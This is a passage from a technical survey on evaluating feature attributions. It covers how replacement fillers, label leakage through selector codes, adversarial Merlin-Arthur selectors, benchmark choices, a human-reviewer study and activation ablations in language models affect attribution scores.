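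Suppose a classifier must say whether an object is on the left or the right. Both are equally likely, so the class carries one bit of information. A good attribution marks the object, and a deletion test paints it grey. The remaining pixels add nothing to what the mask reveals, so the first term is 0. The mask shows where the object was, so the mask term is 1. The grey patch is visible in the image, so the mitigator is 0. The total is therefore 1 bit, which means a retrained classifier will still be right every time and a correct attribution gets the worst possible score. A filler that left no trace would raise the mitigator to 1 and reduce the total to 0, which is the correct result.

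Rong and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained networks on only the masks from eight attribution methods, without pixel values. Masks from a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients gave almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for complete photographs. Another small network could identify the pixels filled with the average colour almost perfectly, so the mitigator was close to zero. An accurate attribution mask for a photograph of a horse partly shows the horse's shape, so high accuracy from masks alone doesn't mean that the attributions are bad. However, the shapes in the masks can raise or lower an attribution method's score in a retraining test.

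They call their remedy minimally revealing imputation. The filled image should reveal almost nothing about the mask, and nothing once the class is known. The mask term and the mitigator then nearly cancel, because their difference equals I(x′; M) − I(x′; M | C). Complete independence is not possible in general, because the image and the mask both depend on the class and so share information.

The method sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Because missing pixels can neighbour each other, the method solves for all of them together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't detect the averaging.

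With the average colour as filler, removing the most important pixels first ranked the eight methods in an order unrelated to the one from removing the least important first, with a rank correlation of −0.01 after retraining. The new filler raised this to 0.61. It also made retraining largely unnecessary. When the most important pixels were removed first, the correlation between the rankings with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84. Skipping retraining cut the time to score one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds. On a larger collection of food photographs, the new filler improved agreement between the two removal orders with retraining but slightly reduced it without retraining.

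### Selectors that learn a code

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) showed that training can lead a network to encode the answer in its choice of inputs, even when nobody intends it. The paper studied explanation methods that jointly train a selector, which chooses a few inputs, and a predictor, which names the class from those inputs alone. One such method, L2X, could keep only one pixel of each handwritten digit, yet its predictor was right 96.0% of the time. Since no single pixel identifies a digit, the selector had done the classification itself and encoded the result in the position of the pixel it kept.

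Jethani and colleagues prove that the training objective rewards encoding the class in the choice of kept inputs. If the full input determines the class and there are at least as many inputs as classes, the best solution keeps at most one input, however many inputs the class really depends on. The choice can also encode uncertainty, since d inputs allow 2^d masks and each can stand for a different set of class probabilities.

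A code can also hide an important input. Suppose that for patients with chest pain, the best predictor of death is heart imaging when troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, and a chest X-ray when it is normal. A selector can keep only the relevant image and leave out troponin, because the predictor can infer whether troponin was abnormal from which image it receives. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, prove a more general result for inputs that matter only through the range they fall in, such as positive or negative. If removed inputs are replaced with a fixed baseline, a selector and predictor trained together can leave out such an input at least as often as its most common range occurs, without losing accuracy. In their simulations, the two ranges were equally common, and a method called INVASE selected the input only about 51% of the time, although it always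 mattered.

The 2021 study solves this by training the evaluating network on random masks. EVAL-X keeps each input with probability 1/2, regardless of its value. These masks don't depend on the class, so the network can't learn a code from them. When it was given the single pixels L2X selected, it was right 11.4% of the time, about as good as guessing. ROAR can't expose the code this way because it trains new networks on the selections themselves.

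REAL-X, the researchers' own selector, learns with a predictor trained on random masks. EVAL-X classified 86.7% of digits correctly from REAL-X's selections. Two radiologists also ranked four methods' selections on 50 chest X-rays by whether they showed enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and L2X came last with 3.57.

The choice of kept inputs can give the answer away even without joint training. *Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024) tested standard attribution methods on synthetic data built from logical rules. Methods such as Integrated Gradients rarely put information into the mask on simple rules, but on some more complex ones, including rules based on exclusive-or, the masks consistently carried information that retrained models could use.

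### Methods that see the label

Many attribution methods, including SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients, explain one class at a time. A tester who asks for an explanation of the correct class therefore gives the method the label. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) prove that a few inputs chosen by such a method can predict the label better than the full set of inputs does.

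In their example, x1 is a random number between 0 and 1, x2 is always ½, and the label is 1 with probability (x1 + x2)/2. The method keeps one input, the larger if the label is 1 and the smaller if it is 0. Suppose x1 = 0.2, so that the label is 1 with probability 0.35. If the label is 0, the method keeps x1, which gives the correct label a probability of 0.65, the same as with both inputs. If the label is 1, the method keeps x2, which alone gives the correct label a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.35. Over all values of x1, the average log-likelihood of the correct label is −0.55 with one input and −0.65 with both, where higher is better. If the choice of input didn't depend on the label, using less information couldn't improve this average, so the gain must come from the label.

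A method that sees only the input can't do this. The label can then affect the selection only through the input:

y → x → x_S.

By the data processing inequality, nothing computed from x can contain more information about y than x does, so I(x_S; y) ≤ I(x; y). A predictor that receives only the selection therefore cannot have a higher average log-likelihood than the ideal predictor with the full input.

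The L2X result is consistent with the proof. L2X's selector sees only the image, and the predictor's 96.0% is below the 97.8% of a network that received complete digits. The proof limits how much information a selection can carry, but that information can be in the mask instead of the kept values. A method that never sees the label can therefore still make one pixel look sufficient.

Explaining the predicted class also avoids giving the method the true label, but the selected inputs can still make the prediction look too certain. Jethani and colleagues imagine a model that gives a patient a 52% chance of dying. A doctor with time to read only the highlighted notes may see the passages that support this prediction and miss those that count against it.

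They tested seven methods on electrocardiograms, retinal photographs and hospital discharge summaries. When the methods explained the true class, the highest-ranked inputs often predicted it better than the full inputs did. They then tried a Shapley method that never sees the label and scores S by how closely it preserves the probabilities of all the classes:

v(S) = −D_KL( p(y | x) ‖ p(y | x_S) ),

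where D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. This version generally did no better than the full input. The few small exceptions must come from errors in the evaluating model, since the proof rules out a leak of this kind.

Later work defines the leak more generally. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations That Reveal All Through the Definition of Encoding*, define it as a conditional dependence they call encoding, in which the method's choice of inputs gives information about the label beyond what the kept values give. They also found encoding in explanations written by a large language model. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, distinguish leakage about the label from leakage about other features, derive necessary and sufficient conditions for avoiding both, and propose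 a selector that they prove meets them. Choosing inputs one at a time, with each choice based only on values already shown, is one safe procedure. Anyone who sees the kept values could then reproduce the choice, so the choice gives no further information about the label.

A selection can score well on EVAL-X and still encode the prediction. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) deliberately encoded predictions in film reviews by choosing words according to how strongly they are associated with each label. With ten words per review, EVAL-X's accuracy was 83.7%, too high for the selections to be flagged as encoding. Random masks prevent the evaluator from learning an arbitrary code, but the words "dull" and "tedious" suggest a bad review to any evaluator, even if the selector left out ten words of praise.

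### A helpful selector and a hostile one

Wäldchen and colleagues instead add an adversary, using names from interactive proofs, a topic in the theory of computation. Arthur is a classifier that receives only a small part of each input, called a feature. Two selectors send features to Arthur. Merlin is trained to lead Arthur to the correct class, and Morgana is trained to lead it to the wrong one. Arthur is not told which selector sent a feature and may answer "don't know".

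The sea-and-sky code fails under these rules because Morgana can send the sky from a photograph of a boat, and Arthur will answer "island". Arthur does better by answering "don't know" to both sea and sky, and Merlin then has to send something that distinguishes the classes, such as part of the boat. L2X's code would fail for the same reason if Morgana could find the pixel that stands for a 3 in a picture of an 8.

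Two error rates, both measurable on test data, summarise how well this works. Completeness is the share of inputs for which Merlin's feature leads Arthur to the right class, and it is at least 1 − ε_c in each class. Soundness is the share for which Morgana fails to produce the wrong class, and it is at least 1 − ε_s. The quantity of interest is the precision of Merlin's features. To calculate it, one draws an input at random, takes the feature Merlin selects from it, finds all the inputs that contain the same feature, and counts how many belong to the same class. The sea has a precision of 1/2. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that the average precision is at least

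1 − ε_c − (κ/α) ε_s / ( 1 − ε_c + (κ/α) ε_s / B ).

B is the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller, and κ and α describe the data and Morgana's skill. If Merlin's features also occurred in the other class, Morgana could send them from there, so if she rarely succeeds, such features must be rare.

With κ, α and B equal to 1 and both error rates at 5%, the precision must be at least 0.90. For two equally common classes, the features then carry at least 0.53 of the one bit needed to identify the class. If every photograph contains both sea and sky, their code has ε_c = 0 and ε_s = 1, and the bound falls to 0.5, which is exactly the precision of those features.

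The theorem applies to problems with two classes in which each input has a definite class. Its less familiar assumptions concern α and κ. The relative success rate α compares how often Morgana succeeds with Merlin's features in the wrong class to how often Merlin succeeds with them in the right class. Morgana's search can be imperfect, but if it is much worse than Merlin's, a low ε_s means little.

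κ, the asymmetric feature correlation, is large when features are spread over many inputs in one class and crowded into a few in the other. Suppose one class has six pictures of one fruit each and one picture of six fish, and the other has six pictures of one fish each and one picture of six fruit. Each particular fruit or fish appears once in each class, so its precision is 1/2. Yet Merlin can use any fruit to mean the first class and any fish to mean the second. This fails only for the two crowded pictures, which are also the only ones that Morgana can exploit, so both error rates are 1/7. If we wrongly took κ to be 1, the bound would promise a precision of 0.71. The correct value, κ = 6, gives 0.36, which is true but weak.

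Nobody can currently verify that κ is small for a real dataset. Wäldchen and colleagues conjecture that even where harmful sets of features exist, Merlin would find them hard to compute. In tests on pairs of handwritten digits, the measured precision always exceeded the bound calculated by assuming moderate values for both constants. The bound was close to the measured precision for larger features but far below it for very small ones.

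The researchers also tested whether Merlin could hide discrimination. Using census records, they trained the system to accept only men, while Merlin could send just one of 12 features and paid a penalty, β, for sending "sex". Without a soundness requirement, a penalty of 3.5 was enough to make Merlin send education for men and working hours for women. Neither feature states a person's sex, but Merlin's choice between them revealed it. When the researchers trained for at least 90% soundness, Merlin went back to sending "sex" despite the same penalty. Raising the penalty to 10 made Merlin stop sending "sex" again, but accuracy fell to 45%, close to chance, so the system no longer discriminated.

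Wäldchen and colleagues removed marital status and relationship from the data because both correlate strongly with sex. If these features are left in, Merlin can use them to convey a person's sex. An adversary prevents Merlin from creating correlations through the choice of features but doesn't remove those already in the data. In an audit, someone would still have to decide whether using marital status amounts to discrimination.

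### Hiding the selection with a realistic filler

Ellinson and colleagues try to prevent the leak by changing the filler. They argue that if filled inputs have the same distribution as real ones, nothing in them reveals which values are original, so the choice of kept inputs can't pass a code to the predictor. For a fixed set S, the filled input has the distribution p(x_S) q(r | x_S), which equals the data distribution exactly when q is the conditional distribution. They conclude that exact conditional replacement makes leakage theoretically impossible.

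In the sea-and-sky example, if the selector keeps only the sea, an exact filler generates a boat half the time and an island half the time. The classifier can't recover the class, which correctly shows that the sea is uninformative.

The general claim is too strong because the proof treats S as fixed, while the selector chooses S after seeing the input. Suppose a record lists twelve independent fair coin tosses and the label is the result of the first. The selector always hides the first toss. If the label is heads, it keeps the heads among the other eleven and hides the tails. If the label is tails, it does the opposite. The filler replaces each hidden toss with a new fair toss, which is exact conditional replacement because the tosses are independent. Each of the eleven now matches the label 75% of the time, so a majority vote among them gives the right answer about 97% of the time. This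 works even though the original eleven tosses are independent of the label, and the predictor doesn't need to know which ones the selector kept.

Ellinson and colleagues notice the same problem when discussing knockoffs, whose guarantee also requires a fixed set, but they do not apply it to their main argument. Their training objective does discourage this particular code, because it penalises keeping many inputs and the solution that doesn't encode the answer in its choice of inputs keeps only one.

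In practice, Hide&Seek draws replacements from the product of marginals, not the conditional distribution, and mixes each one with the original value in proportions that the selector learns. To infer the mask from the inputs, the predictor would then have to learn how they normally relate to one another and detect when they don't. In the simulations where INVASE found the decisive input about half the time, Hide&Seek's median rate was 100%. Its average stayed above 99.4% even when every pair of inputs had a correlation of 0.9. Knockoffs, which approximate conditional replacement more closely, gave similar or worse selections. These results are good evidence against one kind of leak in small simulated tables, but they don't rule out other ways the selection could encode the answer.

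### Why closing one leak can open the other

For a fixed S, a replacement that completely hides the mask also restores evidence. The filled input looks completely real only if the replacement preserves every relation between the kept and removed inputs, including those that let the filler rebuild what the tester removed. For example, a filler hides the mask around the ship by putting back the water, which is the evidence the tester removed.

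The two matching coins show the trade-off exactly. Suppose a tester keeps the second coin and replaces the first. Each replacement either restores the first coin or produces a mismatched pair, which reveals that something is missing, so a filler can produce fewer mismatches only by restoring the coin more often. Conditional replacement always restores the coin, while marginal replacement restores it half the time. A filler that used each method half the time would restore the coin 75% of the time and produce a mismatch 25% of the time.

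The same holds for larger inputs. Under marginal replacement with a fixed S, the divergence of the filled inputs from real ones is

D_KL( p(x_S, x_R) ‖ p(x_S) p(x_R) ) = I(x_S; x_R),

the mutual information between the kept and removed parts. This is also the most information about the removed values that a conditional filler can restore, since it knows them only through x_S. The more closely the two parts are related, the easier a marginal replacement is to detect and the more a conditional one can rebuild.

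Rong and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Besides the average colour and the neighbour-based filler, they tried a generative network, which hid the mask best. They replaced the half of each photograph that smoothed Integrated Gradients ranked highest, then gave the filled images to the original classifier without retraining it. The classifier was right 14.7% of the time with the average colour, 45.6% with the neighbour-based filler and 66.6% with the generative one. Some of the increase must come from more natural images, and some may come from restored evidence, but accuracy alone can't separate the two effects. The generative filler also added false details, such as new patterns on a dog's coat, and Rong and colleagues recommend the simpler, neighbour-based filler.

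How much a tester needs to hide the mask depends on whether the model trained on the selections. A classifier that never trained on them hasn't learned an arbitrary code, so the tester can use marginal replacement without worrying about one. The classifier can still respond to a shape it already knows, like the black cat cut out of static. Networks that train on the selections, as in ROAR or L2X, can learn any code the filler leaves visible, so the tester needs to hide the mask more carefully.

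Training with random masks prevents a network from learning a code, even though the network can still see the mask, but it doesn't avoid the other problem. Like other models trained with hidden inputs, an ideal EVAL-X infers whatever the kept inputs predict. If the label is the first of the two matching coins, the second would still seem sufficient.

Merlin-Arthur classifiers come closest to avoiding the trade-off. Wäldchen and colleagues fill the hidden pixels with a baseline or random values, so Arthur, the classifier, can often see the mask. But training penalizes Arthur for relying on the mask as a code for the class, because Morgana selects pixels to mislead it. The method doesn't need a generator to make the image look real, so no generator can paint the water back in. However, the guarantee covers only Arthur, not an existing classifier.

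## Whether benchmarks or users can settle the choice

An analyst who finds none of these arguments decisive might compute attributions with several kinds of replacement and measure which describe the model best. This comparison still requires choosing a replacement first, because computing the usual fidelity scores, such as the areas under deletion and insertion curves, also involves replacing features.

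### How a score favours its own baseline

A linear model shows the problem exactly. Let f(x) = Σ w_i x_i, and let the deletion score be the sum of the outputs after each deletion, where lower is better. Replacing input i with the baseline value b_i lowers the output by

c_i = w_i (x_i − b_i),

whatever has happened to the other inputs. The input deleted first lowers the output at all d steps, the second at d − 1 steps, and so on. The score is therefore lowest when the inputs with the largest c_i go first. But c_i is also the credit that Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley give to input i when they use the same b, so the score always puts an attribution that shares its baseline in first place.

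Take f = 3x1 + x2 at the point (1, 2), where the output is 5. With a zero baseline the credits are 3 and 2, so x1 ranks first. If the average record is (0.9, 0), a baseline at the average gives credits of 0.3 and 2, so x2 ranks first. The deletion scores are:

| Ranking | Scored with zero | Scored with the average |
|---|---|---|
| x1 first (zero-baseline attribution) | 2 | 7.4 |
| x2 first (average-baseline attribution) | 3 | 5.7 |

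Each attribution wins when the score uses its baseline and loses when it doesn't.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) proves which ranking of inputs gets the best deletion score in a linear model under two baselines. If the score replaces inputs with zero, the best ranking is by weight times input, w_i x_i. Gradient-times-input, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline, RISE and replacing one input at a time all give this ranking. If the score instead adds noise between 0 and 1 to each input, the best ranking depends only on the weights, and Picard and colleagues conclude that plain gradients and SmoothGrad are optimal. The same methods are optimal for insertion.

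The second proof seems to contain a sign error. The noise averages ½, so adding it to an input with a positive weight raises the output, and the deletion score is lowest when noise is added first to the inputs with the most negative weights. This order is the reverse of the gradient's ranking. Adding noise also leaves the original value partly in place, whereas the noise fillers in the paper's experiments overwrite the pixel. The main point still holds, because the best ranking depends on how the score alters the inputs.

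Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, measured the effect in a ResNet-50. They computed Shapley values with four fillers: the average colour, patches from random training images, a colour taken from the same image, and a simple inpainting algorithm that extends the surrounding pixels. They then evaluated each set of values with two scores, computing each score with all four fillers, which gave eight comparisons. In six of them, the Shapley values computed with the same filler as the score ranked first, and in the other two they were less than 0.002 behind the best. When the score used the inpainting algorithm, Shapley values computed with that algorithm got 0.47 and those computed with the average colour got 0.40, on a scale where a random ranking gets 0.

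Blücher and colleagues find it reassuring that even the mismatched Shapley values beat every other method, the best of which, LRP, scored 0.35. That is a fair defence of the benchmark for comparing Shapley values with LRP. It doesn't help an analyst choose a filler for Shapley values, because the match largely decides the result when fillers are compared.

### Changing the filler changes the winner

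Picard and colleagues scored more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They used 11 fillers, including zero, the average colour, a random colour, two kinds of noise, shuffled pixels and patches with scrambled frequencies. The methods' deletion rankings changed substantially with the filler, and they were equally unstable on a vision transformer.

This leaves room for manipulation, intended or not. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, scored three methods on handwritten digits. Plain gradients did best when the filler was uniform noise (20.2 against 25.2 for LRP, where lower is better), but LRP did best with blurring (19.3 against 23.0). They then searched through 18 ordinary combinations of settings, varying the filler, the number of pixels replaced per step and whether to normalise the attributions. They could make any of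 the three methods win on a set of small medical images, but had less room to change the result on ImageNet.

One proposal is to rank the methods under every reasonable setting and average the ranks. This makes it harder to pick a filler that favors a particular method, though someone still has to decide which settings are reasonable. Averaging also treats the results under different fillers as noisy measurements of one quantity. If a zero baseline and marginal replacement measure different things, a method with a good average rank may not be the best for either.

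Insertion looked much better in Picard and colleagues' experiment, where the ranking of the methods in 14,000 explanations of the ResNet-50 stayed fairly stable across all 11 fillers. To find out why, they estimated how implausible each partly filled image was by measuring the distance between the network's internal features for that image and for the nearest training image. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the training distribution, whereas about 80% of the deletion score came from early steps in which the image was still mostly intact.

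One proposed explanation for the stable insertion rankings is that the insertion test starts from an image made entirely of filler, so it rewards any method that quickly restores something the network can handle. Mostly the same methods do this regardless of the filler. The stable rankings may therefore reflect how the network recovers from strange images more than how it classifies ordinary ones. The insertion rankings were also less stable on the vision transformer.

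### Tabular data

In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (2021), Haug, Zürn and colleagues looked for the best baseline for tabular data. They computed attributions with KernelSHAP, DeepSHAP, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients on five datasets, covering smartphone motion, card fraud, crime rates, spam and reoffending. For each baseline, they replaced the highest-attribution inputs with random noise and measured how far the model's classification performance fell.

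No baseline was best everywhere. A constant, a blurred copy of the record, Gaussian noise around the record and the average over training records generally did well. Uniform noise and the most distant possible record did worse, and often did little or no better than a random ranking. On the fraud data, all the baselines did equally well.

Haug and colleagues suggest that attributions improve as the baseline comes closer to the distribution of the data, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. They standardised the continuous inputs, so for those inputs a baseline of zero is the average, and its good result is not independent of the average's. They centred their Gaussian noise on the record being explained, not on the data. Uniform noise may have failed simply because a few outliers can stretch an input's range so far that values in the middle resemble no real record.

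Circularity does not fully explain the results, since the test used random noise as its filler and uniform noise still made a poor baseline. But Sturmfels and colleagues had found uniform baselines competitive on images, so a ranking from one kind of data is a weak guide to another.

### Removing information without producing strange images

Picard and colleagues then set two requirements for a good benchmark filler. It should remove information, measured by how far the network's class scores fell as the filler covered more of the image, and it should keep the image close to the training data. None of the existing fillers met both requirements. Those that removed the most information also produced the images least like the training data, and the ResNet-50 confidently assigned a class to several images that contained only filler.

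Inpainting can restore the evidence that a deletion test is meant to remove. In Picard and colleagues' example, a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct attribution marks the snow, the deletion test removes it, and the inpainter paints more snow. If an attribution wrongly marks the dog, the inpainter covers the dog with snow too, adding to the classifier's evidence. In a second example, they removed either scattered random pixels or a structured region, and a diffusion model rebuilt nearly the same picture both times, so a random attribution and a structured one would get similar deletion scores. Unlike the evidence on the other fillers, these examples are illustrations rather than measurements, but they show how a conditional filler can prevent a fidelity score from separating good attributions from bad ones.

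Blücher and colleagues remove random patches and record how much probability the classifier still gives to the original class. They count a high value in the filler's favour, as a sign that it hasn't confused the classifier. A diffusion model got the highest values. Picard and colleagues would see those values as a sign that the filler hasn't removed enough, and would count them against it.

The output alone can't show which reading is right. Blücher and colleagues have some independent evidence from a vision transformer that can leave patches out altogether. Its outputs and internal features were similar whether patches were left out or filled in by a diffusion model, so the diffusion model probably added little that the transformer couldn't infer from the visible patches. But the test used random gaps, which usually leave some of every object visible, whereas a deletion test that follows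 a good attribution would remove all the snow at once.

Picard and colleagues' own solution is a baseline made for each network. They search for an image that produces zero activation in the network's penultimate layer, so that only the constant terms in the last layer determine the output. If f_ℓ is the network up to that layer, the search solves

φ* = argmin ‖ f_ℓ( F⁻¹( r e^{iφ} ) ) ‖².

Here F⁻¹ turns a set of frequencies into an image, and r fixes the strength of each frequency at its average in the dataset, which keeps the result somewhat like a natural image. The optimiser adjusts only the phases φ, which determine where the patterns fall. The resulting images differ greatly between networks, which supports the view that no single image is empty for all of them.

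This baseline achieved a better trade-off than the existing fillers, removing information more efficiently while staying closer to the training data. This is partly because the optimiser pushes the network's activations to zero, and both measures of success are computed from those activations. An image that is neutral as a whole may also stop being neutral when it covers only part of a photograph. The new baseline is therefore a reasonable candidate for deletion tests, but the result doesn't establish that the attributions that rank highest with it are the most accurate.

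### Scores designed to be stable

Blücher and colleagues tried to fix the score rather than the filler. They ranked six attribution methods and a random ordering in 40 set-ups, covering every combination of five fillers, four patch sizes and two versions of a ResNet-50. Removing the most important patches first gave 17 different rankings, and removing the least important first gave 23.

They traced much of the disagreement to the result for a random order. Suppose the area under the curve is A when the order is random. A good attribution can lower the area by at most A when it removes the most important patches first, and raise it by at most 1 − A when it removes the least important first. If the filler disrupts the classifier badly, A is small, and the first test has little room to separate the methods. If the filler is gentle, the second test has little room. The symmetric relevance gain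 adds the two improvements:

(A − area with most important first) + (area with least important first − A).

A cancels, leaving the area between the two curves. In the same 40 set-ups, this score gave only seven different rankings, which differed only in the order of neighbouring methods near the bottom.

Picard and colleagues tested the combined score with 12 methods and 10 fillers and found it as unstable as deletion and insertion. They think the original test lacked fillers that remove a lot of information. Rankings are also more likely to differ when there are more methods to rank, so the two results are not directly comparable.

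The linear example suggests a more basic limit to subtracting the curves. Subtraction cancels the filler's overall effect on the output, but not a change in which input matters more. With a zero filler, the ranking that puts x1 first gets a combined score of 3 − 2 = 1, so it is the better ranking. With the average as the filler, the same ranking gets 5.7 − 7.4 = −1.7, so it is the worse one.

The filler matters much less if the network has learned to handle missing inputs, as the agent in the Connect Four tournament had. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, divided each ImageNet photograph into 16 patches and fine-tuned networks with one random patch missing from half the images. They then deleted each patch in turn and checked whether the patches with the highest attributions caused the largest drops in the network's output. The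 ranking of 23 attribution methods with a zero filler had a correlation of 0.99 with their ranking with random noise and 0.96 with their ranking with blurring.

Fine-tuning changed the ResNet-50 only slightly. Its accuracy on intact images rose from 76.1% to 76.9%, and the probability it gave to the correct class changed by 0.049 on average, compared with a difference of 0.133 between the original ResNet-50 and a network of another design. The patches were chosen at random, so the gaps couldn't reveal the class. With a zero filler, Integrated Gradients scored better with a uniform-noise baseline than with a zero baseline, so the score did not simply depend on whether the baseline matched the filler.

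This is the strongest evidence that a benchmark can be independent of its filler, but the benchmark still implies a choice of reference distribution. A network trained on images with black, noisy or blurred gaps learns to treat each filler mainly as a sign that a patch is missing. As with other models trained this way, its ideal output is then the probability of the class given the visible patches, which is what conditional replacement estimates. The benchmark also removes only one patch at a time, so if two patches contain the same evidence, deleting either may cause no drop.

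Even a fixed filler doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that an attribution method for language models can get a lower faithfulness score merely because its pattern of attributions causes the test to remove more of the text. It proposes adjusting the scores for the expected loss of information.

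### What human reviewers found clear

If fidelity scores can't settle which replacement to use, testing the explanations with the people who use them might. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight kinds of Shapley value in a study with 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts. They completed 3,735 case reviews using data on maternal health, credit, home loans, income and card fraud.

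In each review, a participant saw a model's risk score, a bar chart of the four inputs with the largest Shapley values, short sentences generated from those values, and the case data. They decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and marked the explanation as clear or confusing. The kind of Shapley value varied at random, while the screen layout stayed the same. Some cases had no explanation, for comparison.

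Six of the eight kinds use replacements described earlier. The paper calls the product of marginals "joint-marginal". The other two compare a case with altered versions that would get a different decision (search counterfactual) or with records whose model output falls in a chosen range (filtered by output). The results were:

| Replacement | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
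|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| Average baseline | 0.19 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| Uniform noise | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| Joint marginal | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
| Product of marginals | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Conditional | 0.16 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
| Search counterfactual | 0.20 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
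| Filtered by output | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |

The last three columns are odds ratios, adjusted for case difficulty and participant experience. A clarity of 1.52 means the odds of a "clear" rating were 52% higher than for the average explanation. Confidence and accuracy are relative to cases with no explanation.

Participants rated the product of marginals clearest, even though it ignores every relation between the removed inputs. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues suggest that explanations that are true to the model may be easier to follow. But the joint marginal is just as true to the model, and its lower rating is within the margin of error, so the study doesn't establish a preference between the two.

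Better benchmark scores did not predict better ratings from participants. The zero baseline had the best deletion score but the lowest clarity rating. The values filtered by output had the best insertion score and gave the most concentrated explanations, yet participants rated them as confusing. Across individual cases, none of the standard scores correlated with higher clarity or confidence, and participants were less confident when explanations were concentrated on fewer inputs.

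Clearer explanations were also not associated with better decisions, and no kind of explanation reliably changed accuracy. The estimates are imprecise, and for the product of marginals they are compatible with odds of a correct decision from about 20% lower to about 70% higher. The study could therefore have missed a moderate benefit, but it gives no reason to expect one.

Conditional replacement, search counterfactuals and the average baseline raised participants' odds of giving a higher confidence rating by about half, with no matching gain in accuracy. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, in which people rely on a system more than its accuracy justifies. Participants were also much less accurate when the model's score was far from the truth, as one would expect if they followed the model, though such cases may also be hard for anyone.

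The screens were identical, but some kinds of explanation were approximated less accurately than others. To produce explanations quickly, the researchers trained networks to predict each kind of Shapley value. The predicted top input matched the one from a slower, more accurate calculation 90% of the time for the zero baseline, but only 63% for conditional replacement and 53% for search counterfactuals. Participants' opinions of conditional explanations may therefore partly reflect approximation errors. Yet the two kinds with the least accurate approximations raised confidence the most.

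Participants also couldn't check whether the model had used the inputs in the chart. In the matching-coins example, a chart that splits the credit between the coins could look as clear as one that gives it all to the coin the model uses. Clarity ratings can help a designer choose how to present an explanation, but they can't show that conditional replacement has credited an input the model doesn't use.

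## Replacing internal activations and reasoning steps in language models

Researchers also run removal tests inside a language model, replacing the output of one of its components, or a sentence in the reasoning it writes before it answers, rather than pixels or input words. The result still depends on what they use as the replacement.

A transformer, the design behind most language models, keeps a list of numbers for each token (usually a word or part of a word). Attention heads copy information from one token's list to another's, and MLP blocks process each list separately. Each component adds its output to the lists, and later components take the totals as input. An ablation replaces a component's output with other values.

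### Four kinds of ablation

Let h(x) be a component's output for input x, and let f(x; h ← r) be the model's output when r replaces h(x). Researchers commonly choose r in one of four ways:

- Zero ablation sets r = 0, so the component adds nothing.
- Mean ablation sets r = E[h(X)], the component's average output over a reference set of inputs.
- Resample ablation sets r = h(X′), the component's output for another input X′, drawn at random.
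- Optimal ablation, which Maximilian Li and Lucas Janson proposed in 2024, uses the constant that does the least damage: r = argmin_a E[ L( f(X; h ← a) ) ], where L is the model's loss.

Zero, mean and optimal ablation all use fixed baselines, though in optimal ablation an optimiser chooses the value. Resample ablation is marginal replacement if X′ is drawn from the whole dataset.

Suppose a component outputs 4 for half the inputs and 6 for the other half. The table gives the average squared change in the model's output for two models, one whose later layers pass h on unchanged and one whose later layers compute (h − 5)²:

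| Later layers compute | Zero | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | 26 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| (h − 5)² | 576 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the first model, the output depends on whether h is 4 or 6. Mean ablation removes that information and raises the loss by 1, the variance of h. Resample ablation raises the loss by 2 because the random draw adds its own variance. Zero ablation raises it by 26, of which 25 comes from removing h's constant mean of 5 rather than the information.

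In the second model, the output is 1 whether h is 4 or 6, so resample and optimal ablation both give 0. Mean ablation does not, because it sets h to 5, a value the later layers never normally receive. Zero ablation is much worse for the same reason.

Optimal ablation replaces a component's activation with the constant that gives the lowest average loss, so it measures the smallest increase in loss that any constant replacement can cause. If the loss still rises, the later layers must depend on something in the activation that varies from input to input.

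### What an average over one task leaves in place

Apart from zero ablation, all of these methods depend on a set of reference inputs, which researchers often take from the task they are studying. This can hide a component that the task needs. Suppose a component adds 4 to the score of every capital city when a prompt asks for a capital, and adds 0 when a prompt asks for a currency. A researcher ablates it on the prompt "The capital of France is":

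| Ablation | Reference inputs | Replacement | Drop in the score of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Questions about capitals | 4 | 0 |
| Resample | Questions about capitals | 4 | 0 |
| Mean | Half capitals, half currencies | 2 | 2 |
| Resample | Half capitals, half currencies | 4 or 0 | 2 on average |
| Zero | None | 0 | 4 |

If the test uses only questions about capitals, the component looks unused, even though the model might answer "the euro" without it. Optimal ablation over the same questions can also miss the component's role, because the optimiser can choose 4 as the replacement value.

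Any component's output splits into two parts,

h(x) = E[ h(X) | task ] + d(x),

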